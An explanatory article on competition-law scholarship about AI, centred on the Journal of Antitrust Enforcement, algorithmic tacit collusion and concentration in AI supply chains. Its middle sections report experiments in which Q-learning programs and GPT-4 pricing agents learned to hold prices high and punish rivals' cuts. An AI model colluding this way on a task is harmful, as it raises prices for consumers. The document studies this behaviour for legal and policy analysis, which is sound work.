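# The Journal of Antitrust Enforcement and competition-law scholarship on AI and tech concentration

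## What is the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement, and what has it published on AI?

The Journal of Antitrust Enforcement is an academic journal from Oxford University Press on competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. Competition law bars rival firms from fixing prices, limits what a dominant firm may do to keep others out, and lets public authorities block mergers that would damage competition. The catalogue of Texas A&M University Libraries dates the first issue to April 2013 and lists the journal as appearing twice a year. By 2025 it had at least three issues a year.

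The journal's editors are two law professors, Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and William Kovacic of George Washington University. According to Kovacic's CV, their partnership began in March 2012, a year before the first issue. The University of Oxford's page on the journal still listed both as editors in July 2026. Kovacic had earlier chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal bodies that enforce American competition law. The journal is linked to Oxford's Centre for Competition Law and Policy through Ezrachi, who works there. The centre presents the journal on its website, but Oxford University Press publishes it.

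The Journal of Antitrust Enforcement takes submissions of 8,000 to 15,000 words, including footnotes, which go through peer and editorial review. Most articles require a subscription. MPDL, the digital library of Germany's Max Planck Society, classes the journal as "hybrid", meaning that individual articles can be made free to all under a Creative Commons licence. The editors also choose one paper from each new issue to be free to read.

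### An interest in how authorities work

The Journal of Antitrust Enforcement covers how competition law is applied as well as what it forbids, the focus of much other writing on the subject. Its stated scope includes the design and governance of competition authorities, ways of measuring their performance, the role of judges, cooperation across borders, and leniency, the practice of sparing a cartel member who confesses. It also includes the goals of competition law and how the law relates to sustainability, equality, democracy and human rights. The scope does not list AI or digital markets as separate topics.

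In the journal article *Spamming the regulator* (2023), Marlene Jugl and colleagues described a lobbying strategy that exploits an authority's limited staff and time during merger cases. In *Judicial review of competition law decisions* (2025), Jurgita Malinauskaite examined the Lithuanian judgments that reviewed the national authority's decisions between 2004 and 2024 and found that the courts mostly upheld them.

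The journal also publishes pieces by sitting heads of competition authorities. *Regulating digital platforms* (2023), by Gina Cass-Gottlieb, chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, argued that Australia needed rules set in advance to complement its existing laws, which could not deal with the harms her authority had seen on digital platforms. *What is fair and efficient in the face of climate change?* (2023), by Martijn Snoep, chair of the Dutch authority, argued that competition law should not obstruct competitors who genuinely work together to cut emissions, and that authorities should give them guidance without becoming naive. The third issue of 2025 opened with a piece by Ravneet Kaur, who chairs India's competition commission, and the second issue of 2026 opened with one by Andrea Marván Saltiel, who has headed Mexico's authority. Benoît Coeuré, head of the French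 Autorité de la concurrence, has also written for the journal.

Such articles are good evidence of what an authority intends and how its head justifies it, but weaker evidence that the plan is right, because regulators who argue for new powers would often gain those powers themselves.

### The law behind the articles

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and real competition between them would put the price of petrol at €1.75 a litre. If the owners agree to charge €1.90 instead, they have formed a cartel, which is illegal almost everywhere.

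Now suppose they never speak, but each can see the other's price board from the forecourt. Both charge €1.90, and one owner considers cutting to €1.85. The cut would bring in drivers from across the road for an hour or so, until the other owner matched it. Each would then be selling about as much petrol as before for five cents less, so neither cuts. Economists call this tacit collusion, where prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication because each firm anticipates its rival's reaction. It depends on each owner seeing the other's price and responding quickly. If the boards were hidden, or if a new price took a week to put up, the cut might well be profitable.

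The driver pays €1.90 in both stories, but only the owners who met for a beer have broken the law. Economists call €1.90 a supra-competitive price, meaning it is higher than it would be if firms did not coordinate.

Under EU law, they have broken Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids agreements and concerted practices between firms that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, without reaching an agreement. If one owner texts the other that she is "going up on Monday", and the other raises prices too, a court may well find a concerted practice even though neither promised anything.

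It is still unsettled how little contact between firms is enough to break Article 101. Romania's competition authority found that the insurer Groupama had taken part in a concerted practice to raise motor premiums, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2026 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the court, said that firms need not exchange detailed plans for future prices. A vaguer exchange can be enough if, in the market concerned, it reduces their uncertainty about how the others will behave. The law presumes that a firm which takes part and stays in the market has acted on what it learned, though the Advocate General would let Groupama try to prove that it ignored the information. Article 101 therefore protects uncertainty about rivals, but the silent petrol stations do not break it merely because they have very little.

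American law draws a similar distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a claimant must show some form of agreement, and merely watching a rival's prices does not count. In *Tacita Potentia* (2026), published in the journal *World Competition*, Sudhanwa Sandeep Joshi argues that by requiring concerted action, the United States has given up the means to regulate tacit coordination in concentrated markets. In principle, the EU can also use the doctrine of collective dominance, under which several firms can together count as dominant, but Joshi concedes that authorities have made little use of it.

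Governments can also target the conditions that make tacit collusion easy. Since 1 December 2025, Denmark has banned fuel companies from publishing guide prices, presumably because every filling station can follow a public guide price. The ban involves no accusation against any company. The Danish business ministry expects it to save motorists up to 2,000 kroner a year.

Article 102 of the same treaty deals with single powerful firms. A firm may lawfully dominate a market but may not abuse that position, for instance by foreclosure, which means denying rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete. In July 2018, for example, the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, decided that Google had abused its dominance through its contracts with phone makers, among other things by tying its own apps together and holding back rival versions of Android. The EU's General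 Court struck out one part of the decision in 2022 and set the fine at €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice rejected Google's appeal in 2026. In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act, on monopolisation, does a comparable job, and a firm can break it alone, whereas section 1 requires an agreement.

Merger control works differently again, because the authority usually reviews a deal before it goes through. It can clear the deal, forbid it or attach conditions. According to *Invisible deterrence in merger policy* (2026), by Selcukhan Unekbas and colleagues, companies notified the American authorities of roughly 31,500 mergers between 2001 and 2020. The authorities examined around 970 in detail and blocked about 300. Unekbas and colleagues think such figures do little to prove critics' claim that enforcement is lax, since nobody can count the deals that companies never proposed because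 they expected to lose.

Merger control can also miss purchases of promising start-ups, because firms normally have to notify a merger only if their turnover passes a threshold, and a start-up may have hardly any turnover. In July 2024, Denmark gave its competition authority the power to call in smaller deals. Kathrine Søs Jacobsen Cesko recounts in *The Danish merger control call-in power* (2026) that the authority first used this power in August 2025, on Uber's already completed purchase of the taxi company Dantaxi.

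An authority that finds a problem can order two broad kinds of remedy. Structural remedies change the make-up of the market, typically by making a firm sell part of its business, while behavioural remedies change what the firm does, such as the terms on which it deals with rivals.

Articles 101 and 102 are enforced after the fact. Somebody has to notice the conduct, investigate it, prove it and defend the decision in court, which can take a long time, as it did in the Android case. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets rules in advance. It lists things that very large platforms, which the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", must and must not do. For example, they may not rank their own products more favourably than a competitor's. Most gatekeepers had to comply by 7 March 2024, as Richard Feasey and colleagues note in *The anatomy of the DMA process* (2026). In 2025 the Commission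 imposed its first fines under the act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta, which Alba Ribera Martínez reviews in *Survey on the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

Rules set in advance fit some cases badly. In *Efficiency considerations in DMA procedures* (Journal of Antitrust Enforcement, 2025), Eckart Bueren and Marcel Zober point out that the Commission mostly does not weigh a gatekeeper's individual circumstances, even where the forbidden conduct brings efficiencies, though it has some room to do so when it sets priorities or designs remedies. Whether advance rules are worth this drawback depends a great deal on how fast the market moves and how sure the legislator can be about which conduct does harm. Cass-Gottlieb's article and many of those below are mainly about this choice.

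### Articles on AI, data and platforms since 2020

The relevant articles begin in August 2020 with Beneke and Mackenrodt's *Remedies for algorithmic tacit collusion*, on what could be done about pricing software that learns to collude without an explicit agreement. The others from that year were about data and platforms. Buiten wrote about "free" services that people give up privacy to use. Three more articles followed in December. Takigawa's *Super platforms, big data, and competition law* compares Japan with the United States and the EU, and Balasingham and Jordan wrote about big data in Australian competition law. Dunne's *Platforms as regulators* is about the idea that a platform makes and enforces the rules of its own marketplace.

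In 2021 Frédéric Jenny argued that authorities lacked the tools to assess competition between ecosystems, which are groups of linked products built around one firm. Other articles that year covered Facebook's use of personal data and the dispute between news publishers and platforms. In February 2022 the journal published its first article with AI in the title, in which Christophe Samuel Hutchinson examined how the largest technology companies might use big data and AI to abuse their dominance. It also published articles that year on platform pricing, digital mergers and access to data. In 2023 Jacques Crémer and eight co-authors advised the Commission on how to enforce the DMA.

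Articles on what to do about the largest firms became blunter in 2024. Ezrachi and Robertson asked *Can competition law save democracy?*, Schinkel and van Oosten offered suggestions for *Breaking up Big Tech*, and von Ingersleben-Seip and Georgieva wrote on foreclosure and remedies in data-driven markets. Since then the DMA has become the main subject. The second issue of 2026 has four articles with the act in their titles, including a study by Friso Bostoen and Giorgio Monti of the Commission's first 34 designation decisions. The first issue of 2026 was a special issue on market definition (deciding which products compete with which), and several contributors struggled with ecosystems there too.

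AI is a small part of what the journal publishes. The index X-MOL lists 57 of the journal's pieces from August 2020 to March 2024, and only two, one by Beneke and Mackenrodt and one by Hutchinson, mention AI or algorithms in the title. Another 41 pieces, counting each once, appear in the journal's list of advance articles from July 2024 to April 2025 and in the contents of the third issue of 2025 and the first two of 2026, which CEO, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, reprints in its competition law digest. None of the 41 has AI in its title, but 16 titles mention the DMA, platforms, ecosystems, data, big tech or a similar subject.

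Two titles in 98 is about 2 per cent. The count is rough because the lists have gaps (Coeuré's article is in none of them) and because titles don't cover everything in an article (Takigawa's has a passage on machine learning that its title does not mention). Still, a reader who wants to know what competition lawyers think about AI will learn little from this journal alone. Other journals covered the subject more directly in 2026. The *European Competition Law Review* published Dirk Auer and Mario Zúñiga on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. The *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* published Joseph Harrington on pricing algorithms that competitors buy from the same supplier, and the *European Competition Journal* published Antonio Manganelli on competition in foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

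## Can pricing algorithms collude without an agreement, and what could the law do about it?

In *Remedies for algorithmic tacit collusion* (2020), Beneke and Mackenrodt, both then at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, asked what a competition authority could order if pricing software learned to collude tacitly. Lawyers had already argued at length about whether firms using such software should be liable. Beneke and Mackenrodt thought the answer depended partly on whether an effective remedy existed, because they saw no point in outlawing conduct that no remedy could correct.

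### Why Article 101 does not reach it

They treat it as settled law that Article 101 does not forbid tacit collusion, whether people or programs set the prices. Even a concerted practice requires firms to coordinate in some way and then act in the market because of that coordination. Two shops whose programs read each other's public prices have not coordinated in this sense.

In *Eturas*, travel agencies could be liable for coordinating discounts without ever having spoken to one another, because a message from their shared booking system connected them. Eturas ran the online system, through which the agencies sold package holidays. It told them that it would cap discounts, then changed the software to reduce any discount above 3 per cent to that level unless an agency took extra technical steps. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency which knew of the message could be presumed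 to have joined a concerted practice, unless it had distanced itself, for instance by objecting publicly or reporting the matter to the authority. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. Beneke and Mackenrodt conclude that Article 101 would in most cases not apply when there is no such message and each firm simply uses its own pricing program.

An old objection to extending the law is that a court that forbids firms to take account of one another must say what they should charge instead. To do that, it needs to know their costs, which are hard to establish in litigation. It also seems odd to order a firm to act against its own interest. Beneke and Mackenrodt answer that a large enough fine makes it in the firm's interest to comply. They also reject the idea that the law should tolerate oligopolists' profits as it tolerates a monopolist's. An oligopolist's profit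 depends on its rivals competing weakly, so it may avoid cost-saving investments that would tempt it to undercut them and end the arrangement.

### Why software might spread it

Tacit collusion used to seem like a rare problem, limited to markets with a few similar sellers. Beneke and Mackenrodt think software could make it more common, first because it can respond to price changes faster. The petrol station owner who considered cutting her price to €1.85 could expect an hour of extra customers. If software at the station across the road matches the cut within seconds, she gains almost nothing.

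Pricing software may also be less prone than people to overvalue immediate profit or start price wars in anger. A competitor that cuts its price may be trying to steal customers or merely passing on lower costs, and a firm that confuses the two can start a price war by mistake. A program with enough data may make this mistake less often. It could also predict which price rivals are likely to settle on, which people might need a conversation to work out. This advantage shrinks in unfamiliar situations, such as when a new competitor arrives.

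Beneke and Mackenrodt also argue that software could make collusion harder, because it lets firms charge different customers different prices, and many prices are harder to coordinate than one. But they add that firms could compete for customers who shop around while keeping prices high for those who don't.

A textbook game illustrates what speed and patience do. Suppose *n* sellers with equal costs offer the same product, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If they all charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit π, so each earns π/*n* per period. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes almost the whole of π once. After that, everyone charges cost and earns nothing. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one euro of profit in the next period. Continuing to collude is worth π/(*n*(1 − δ)), which is at least π when

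δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold for δ is 0.5 with two sellers and 0.95 with 20. If firms discount the future continuously at 10 per cent a year and change prices once a year, δ is about 0.905, so collusion among 20 sellers fails. If they change prices weekly, δ is about 0.998 and collusion can last.

The same formula, however, implies that about 520 sellers could collude if they changed prices weekly, and hardly anyone believes that 520 shops could hold a monopoly price just by watching each other. The game shows that collusion can last once firms are colluding, but it does not show that they will start. The theory also does not predict which price the sellers will reach, because many prices between cost and the monopoly price can last in this way (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*). To find that out, researchers have to watch pricing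 programs at work.

### Experiments with learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs in charge of prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation, a situation being the prices that the firms charged recently. Usually the program picks the price with the best estimate, but now and then it tries one at random. After each round it corrects one entry in the table:

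new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is again the discount factor. The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and had no instruction to collude.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Prices typically settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. The programs also punished a price cut with a spell of lower prices, then gradually returned to the old level. This is better evidence of collusion than high prices alone, since a program that has failed to learn may also charge too much. Collusion weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

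The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price a day, even 100,000 rounds would take about 274 years, but at one a minute they would take about ten weeks. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only over periods too long to matter to a firm, and that the results depend on competitors committing to the same algorithm.

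Other sceptics had raised doubts before these experiments. In 2017, Ittoo and Petit complained in *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion* that discussion of regulation was ahead of understanding. They also pointed out that average air fares had fallen since airlines began to use automated pricing. Beneke and Mackenrodt reply that deregulation and new airlines could explain the fall, so the trend does not show what effect the software had. Thibault Schrepel titled a May 2017 article "Here's why algorithms are NOT (really) a thing". Bostoen writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* that the example often cited in that debate, in which Amazon sellers fixed the price of celebrity posters, was an ordinary cartel that used software.

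Ariel Ezrachi, who co-edits the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement, and Maurice Stucke replied to such critics in 2019, in a passage that Sethi quotes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*. They wrote that the critics' arguments had not persuaded enforcers and courts about tacit collusion between ordinary shops, and were unlikely to persuade them about tacit collusion online. This reply is weak because enforcers and courts can be wrong. Newer experiments address the point about slow learning more directly.

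### Experiments with language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices, which it can do without training in the particular market. Two agents each received the recent prices, their own sales and profits, and an instruction to maximise their user's long-run profit. The researchers did 42 runs of 300 rounds, half with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. The first set only repeated the profit goal, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower than under the first set when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

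The agents also wrote plans for the next round. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. A long training period is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk.

However, both agents in the main experiment used the same model and instructions, and real competitors may use different ones. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

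| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The larger and smaller models kept prices high because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. With five sellers, prices fell close to the competitive level. This fits the older view that tacit collusion is mainly a problem of small groups better than it fits the fear that software will spread it everywhere.

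Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm sets up its agent can matter as much. In their market, the cheapest seller takes every customer, and most conventional learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language model agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high when competing with each other. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. Since the same technology can produce either outcome, an authority would learn little from knowing only that a firm uses AI to set prices.

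### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where public price data are unusually detailed. They could not see which stations had bought AI pricing software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available.

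Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because they have better managers. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, and by much more where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher if all had adopted than if none had. Sethi puts the figure at 29 per cent for markets with two stations. Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

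This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it does not show how. The researchers did not know whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If they had, the supplier may have coordinated their prices without any program needing to learn to collude by itself. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, wrote that nobody had yet documented pricing programs learning to collude by themselves in a real market.

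### What an authority could order

Iacobucci (2024) divides the possible legal responses into those aimed at conduct and those aimed at market structure. Beneke and Mackenrodt would use both, and they start with fines. A fine leaves the firm to work out how to change its software, and the firm can include the expected fine in the profit figure that a learning program is designed to maximise. Setting the amount is difficult because the authority needs to know what the competitive price would have been and how likely it was to catch the firm. Beneke and Mackenrodt hope that authorities can use machine learning to estimate the price, but they concede that the chance of detection is harder to estimate. If fines are too high, or are imposed on innocent firms, sellers may give up useful software.

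Collusion may become harder to detect. Investigators have traditionally been suspicious of prices that stay the same when costs change. But software could keep prices high while adjusting them to costs and demand, so that they look competitive.

Most sellers license pricing software from specialists, so Beneke and Mackenrodt suggest making the supplier liable as well. They rely on *AC-Treuhand*, a 2015 judgment in which the Court of Justice confirmed that Article 101 also covers a firm that merely helps others run a cartel. If the program learned to collude by itself, however, it may be hard to show that anyone was at fault. Ezrachi and Stucke have suggested strict liability, which requires no fault, but this too could deter firms from using beneficial software. Beneke and Mackenrodt have limited sympathy for suppliers, some of whom advertise that their products help to avoid price wars.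 But the firm in *AC-Treuhand* had helped others break the law. If no firm has broken it, the supplier has no infringement to assist, so making suppliers liable would first require a change in the law.

Divestitures, orders to sell part of a business, could make the firms in a market less alike. An airline might have to sell airport slots to a low-cost carrier. A pricing program would then recommend different prices to different firms, and they would find it harder to settle on a common price. Unlike a fine, a divestiture does not require an estimate of the chance of detection. But some firms have nothing to sell except their only factory, and splitting up a large business can raise its costs and therefore its prices. Under EU rules, the Commission can impose a structural remedy only if no equally effective behavioural remedy exists, or if the behavioural remedy would burden the firm more.

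Beneke and Mackenrodt regard the benefit of making firms unequal as largely settled, but the experiments are less encouraging. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion survived differences in cost, which is the kind of difference that selling airport slots to a low-cost airline would create. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, unequal patience and unequal data lowered prices much more, but an authority cannot easily create either by selling slots.

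An authority could also prohibit pricing software from matching a rival's price rise, or from raising a price in the expectation that others will follow. Beneke and Mackenrodt see this option as the main change that software brings to the old debate, because nobody could sensibly order a human manager to ignore competitors. But a neural network may contain no readable rule to delete. Withholding data on rivals may not help either, since a program can infer their reactions from changes in its own firm's sales. Such data is also not harmful in itself, because a firm has to know what its rivals charge in order to undercut them.

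An authority could test a pricing program by freezing it so that it stops learning, feeding it invented market data and seeing how it responds to a rival's price cut. Under Beneke and Mackenrodt's proposal, the authority would first make a plausible case from market prices, and the firm would then have to prove that its software did not use collusive strategies. They warn that rivals could use leaked details to reconstruct the program and collude more easily, so the firm might disclose only what the authority needs. Testing a frozen program suits Q-learning better than language models, because a language model's price depends on its instructions, the records it receives and its earlier notes, and can vary from run to run. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover the whole set-up, not only the model and its prompt.

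### Could existing law already cover it?

Beneke and Mackenrodt assume that legislators or courts would have to widen the law. More recent writers have asked how much existing law can cover. Fisher (2025) finds no consensus in the United States on whether it applies to programs that learn to collude by themselves.

Sethi, writing in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* in 2026, argues that American courts tolerate tacit collusion because they cannot reliably tell it from innocent parallel pricing and cannot forbid it without regulating prices. In Sethi's view, software removes both practical obstacles, because experts can read or test a program and a court can order a firm to change it. Using a collusive program would then be an avoidable act from which a court could infer a "tacit agreement", a category that American law already recognises. Sethi cites Beneke and Mackenrodt's article in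 support of orders to change programs, and adds that a court could bar learning programs from using rivals' past prices, so that they could not carry out long punishments.

This depends on separating a program's harmful features from its useful ones, and Sethi is too confident that it can be done. One of the article's "unambiguous" examples of a collusive program is a rule that sets a firm's price at 0.998 times its rival's. The rule follows the rival's price increases and punishes every cut, but it also keeps the firm cheaper than its rival, which most customers would consider competition. The separation is even harder with language models, since Fish and colleagues got high prices from a plain instruction to maximise profit.

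American courts have not accepted the theory so far. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotel prices, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competitors do not form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

Inderst and Thomas (2025), in *Algorithms and Antitrust*, take a more cautious approach to European law. They would compare the current market with one in which the authority blocked particular functions of the software, and ask whether consumers would be better off with the block. This avoids treating every reaction to a rival as suspect. But the authority would have to predict how the altered programs would behave, which is hard because the experiments suggest that small changes in set-up can matter a great deal.

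Harrington's test deals with a narrower problem, competitors that buy pricing software from the same supplier. They may have agreed to adopt it, or each may have thought it a good product. Harrington modeled a market in which many sellers with equal costs face changing demand, and worked out how the supplier would design its program in each case. If the sellers agreed, the supplier acts like a cartel manager, and its clients' average price rises as more firms adopt the software. If they adopted independently, their average price is the same as that of non-adopters, however many firms adopt.

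Surprisingly, when sellers adopt a pricing program independently, its supplier cannot charge more for it by designing it to soften competition. What a seller will pay depends on how much more it earns with the program than without it. If the program raised all its clients' prices, a seller that refused to buy it would benefit too.

To apply the test, an authority would compare clients' prices as adoption grows, allowing for costs, demand and other influences. Sethi endorses the test and says that the pattern can arise only from anticompetitive coordination. Even if that is true, it does not show that anyone agreed to adopt the software. The German petrol stations fit the pattern, and Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, a summary of Harrington's paper, presents them as an application of the test. Yet margins would also rise with adoption if neighbouring stations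 had bought different programs that had each learned to collude, which Article 101 does not forbid. The summary recommends using the test in court alongside other evidence, or for choosing which markets to investigate. It is safer for choosing markets, because an authority does not have to prove an agreement at that stage.

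## Does AI concentrate market power in a few firms?

Collusion requires several firms, but other articles in the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement are about a single firm that rivals can no longer challenge and whether AI helps it keep that position.

### From data to power

Takigawa's 2020 article on "super platforms" such as Google and Amazon starts from two feedback loops. In the first, a platform with many users collects more data, which it uses to improve its service and attract more users. In the second, it uses the data to target advertisements better and spends the extra revenue on the service, which also attracts users. Takigawa argued in the article's 2018 conference draft, *Super Platforms, Big Data, and the Competition Law*, that machine learning speeds up these loops because it analyses the data automatically. Only a few platforms can do this well, so new firms find it hard to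 grow.

Takigawa also gives reasons to doubt that such power lasts. Several firms can use the same data at once, and people can use more than one platform. In Japan, the social network Mixi lost its lead to Facebook, even though Facebook insisted on real names and many Japanese users were reluctant to give theirs online. Takigawa concludes that AI may well protect today's leaders in the medium term, but probably not permanently, and that authorities should examine each market separately. Merger control is the simplest tool, because an authority doesn't have to prove abuse to block a purchase that would create market power.

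Hutchinson's 2022 article extends the argument from having market power to abusing it. According to the abstract on X-MOL, the concern is that technology giants combine data and AI to target online shoppers more precisely, use the resulting power to shut out potential competitors, and then raise prices. The order matters legally because better targeting may simply be a better product, so under Article 102 an authority would have to show that the firm excluded rivals by other means.

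Ezrachi and Robertson (2024) see the harm as political, because voters need undistorted information to make their own choices and digital markets have made manipulation and misinformation easier. In *Digital Democracy and Competition Law* (2024), a companion note for the OECD, Robertson adds that growing concentration gives a few companies great economic power. Among other proposals on Verfassungsblog (2025), Robertson argues that competition authorities should stay independent and demand full disclosure when industry may have captured the experts they consult. This is sensible regardless of the wider theory. The link between concentration and misinformation is less certain, since five platforms competing for attention might spread as many falsehoods as one.

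### The AI supply chain

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, published in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, Maurice Stucke and Ezrachi (2025) examine who controls the production of AI, as distinct from who uses it. They follow the supply chain from chips, cloud computing and data through foundation models to the products people use, and compare it with an ideal market in which every layer has many rivals, no firm works in more than one layer, and customers can easily switch. Hardly any industry matches that ideal, so AI's failure to match it proves little. The article is more useful on how a firm could extend its power from one layer into the next.

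Training a foundation model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia had an estimated 80 per cent of the market in 2024, when demand exceeded supply. A supplier in that position can influence which developers succeed by deciding who gets chips first. It could also punish customers who buy from its rivals, and authorities were looking into whether Nvidia did so.

Developers can rent computing power from a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 67 per cent of the worldwide cloud infrastructure market in 2021. All three have their own models or stakes in companies that make them, so they have a reason to charge rival developers more. Some developers had to wait months for time on the servers, which made partnerships with the providers attractive. Microsoft had reportedly invested over $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, while Google and Amazon had put more than $2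 billion and $4 billion into Anthropic. Some of this money returns to the investors as payment for cloud services. Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive said Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared.

Data helps the largest firms both before and after they release a model. They already have large and varied datasets to train it on. Once the model is on sale, other companies' apps send it their users' questions. The owner can use those questions to improve the model and attract more apps, much as in Takigawa's loops, but only if the contract lets it train on customers' data. People may also be reluctant to leave a model that has learned their preferences.

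Power over a model can then become power over the products built on it. Suppose a company builds a language-teaching app on Google's model, and Google then launches its own. Google could restrict the company's app to a weaker model, slow down its answers or remove it from the Android app store. Stucke and Ezrachi found that OpenAI, Google and Meta all had terms restricting customers from using their services to develop competing models. They also do not expect openness to last. By their account, Google kept Android open until it ran on about three-quarters of the world's mobile devices, then required phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search engine and browser too.

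Some of the evidence is weak. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that OpenAI would favour Microsoft over other customers, but they rely on a statement that Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, generated when they asked it about the partnership.

They also describe five developments that could keep these markets open:

- Developers may need less data, and computing may become cheaper.
- More companies may produce good models. The French developer Mistral said that its model cost about $22 million to train, compared with $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's.
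- Owners may leave their models open enough for others to build real competitors.
- Models may become interchangeable, so that adapting and running them matters more than training them. Cheaper chips than Nvidia's might be enough for that work.
- Generative AI may help small firms to enter other markets, for instance by writing their software.

Stucke and Ezrachi argue that authorities should act against exclusion before a market is concentrated, and should consider separating businesses more often, because digital markets rarely recover once one or two firms have taken them over. They also see limits to what competition can fix, since companies in a race may release models without dealing with the risks.

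### The case against intervening early

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, looks at the same partnerships and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (*Journal of Corporation Law*, 2026), Barnett compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people before they commit crimes.

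Barnett's main example is the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Large platforms are good at supplying money and computing infrastructure, and developers are good at building models, so a partnership lets each specialise. It also lets a developer compete without first building its own data centres. Most developers work with several platforms, which makes it harder for any one of them to cut a developer off. Anthropic, for example, has money from both Google and Amazon. But a developer with two suppliers can still depend on both, especially if both have an interest in competing models.

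Authorities fear monopoly leverage, the use of power in one market to gain power in another. Barnett replies that scholars have generally accepted this theory only in particular circumstances, because selling products together often lowers costs or makes the products work better. Leading firms in digital markets can also lose their position suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, and OpenAI's chatbot may now threaten Google's search engine.

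This history is less comforting than Barnett suggests. Apple and Google, which displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, still control the leading phone operating systems. Barnett also cites Facebook's decline among American teenagers, whose use of it fell from 71 to 32 per cent between 2014–15 and 2022, but a company can keep its power when one of its products loses its lead. The same survey found that teenagers' use of Instagram, which belongs to Facebook's owner, Meta, rose from 52 to 62 per cent.

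*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, treats the cost of training data as an ordinary business expense. It defines a cost as a barrier to entry only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under government intervention. Newcomers can collect public data from the web, buy licences, use free collections or generate synthetic data that imitates real data. Having the right data can also matter more than having a lot of it. A face-recognition program for a large American city will work better if trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one sex or race.

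The paper's best evidence is how quickly others caught up with OpenAI. In September 2023 its GPT-4 had a commanding lead, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had produced models that surpassed it. This makes it hard to argue that a few firms' private data kept everyone else out. Yet few of the firms that could build a good model had many users. The paper reports that in January 2025 ChatGPT and Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, had 73.8 per cent of the market for AI chatbots, and Google's Gemini had another 13.5 per cent.

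### Is innovation a reason to hold back?

Barnett and the Mercatus Center both warn that early intervention could harm innovation. McLean had already criticised this kind of argument in *Innovation against change* (2024), published in the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement. McLean calls it a "rhetoric of innovation" and compares it with the Chicago school, whose members, from the mid-twentieth century, argued against action on large companies by promising low prices. Supporters of the newer argument promise inventions instead. They say that big firms are big because they are good at innovating, that a newcomer could replace them at any time, and that weakening them would help China.

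One of the scholars McLean criticizes is Daniel Spulber, who argued in the same journal in 2023 that innovation can itself increase concentration, because firms with better products win customers from firms with worse ones. High prices relative to costs may then be a poor sign of market power.

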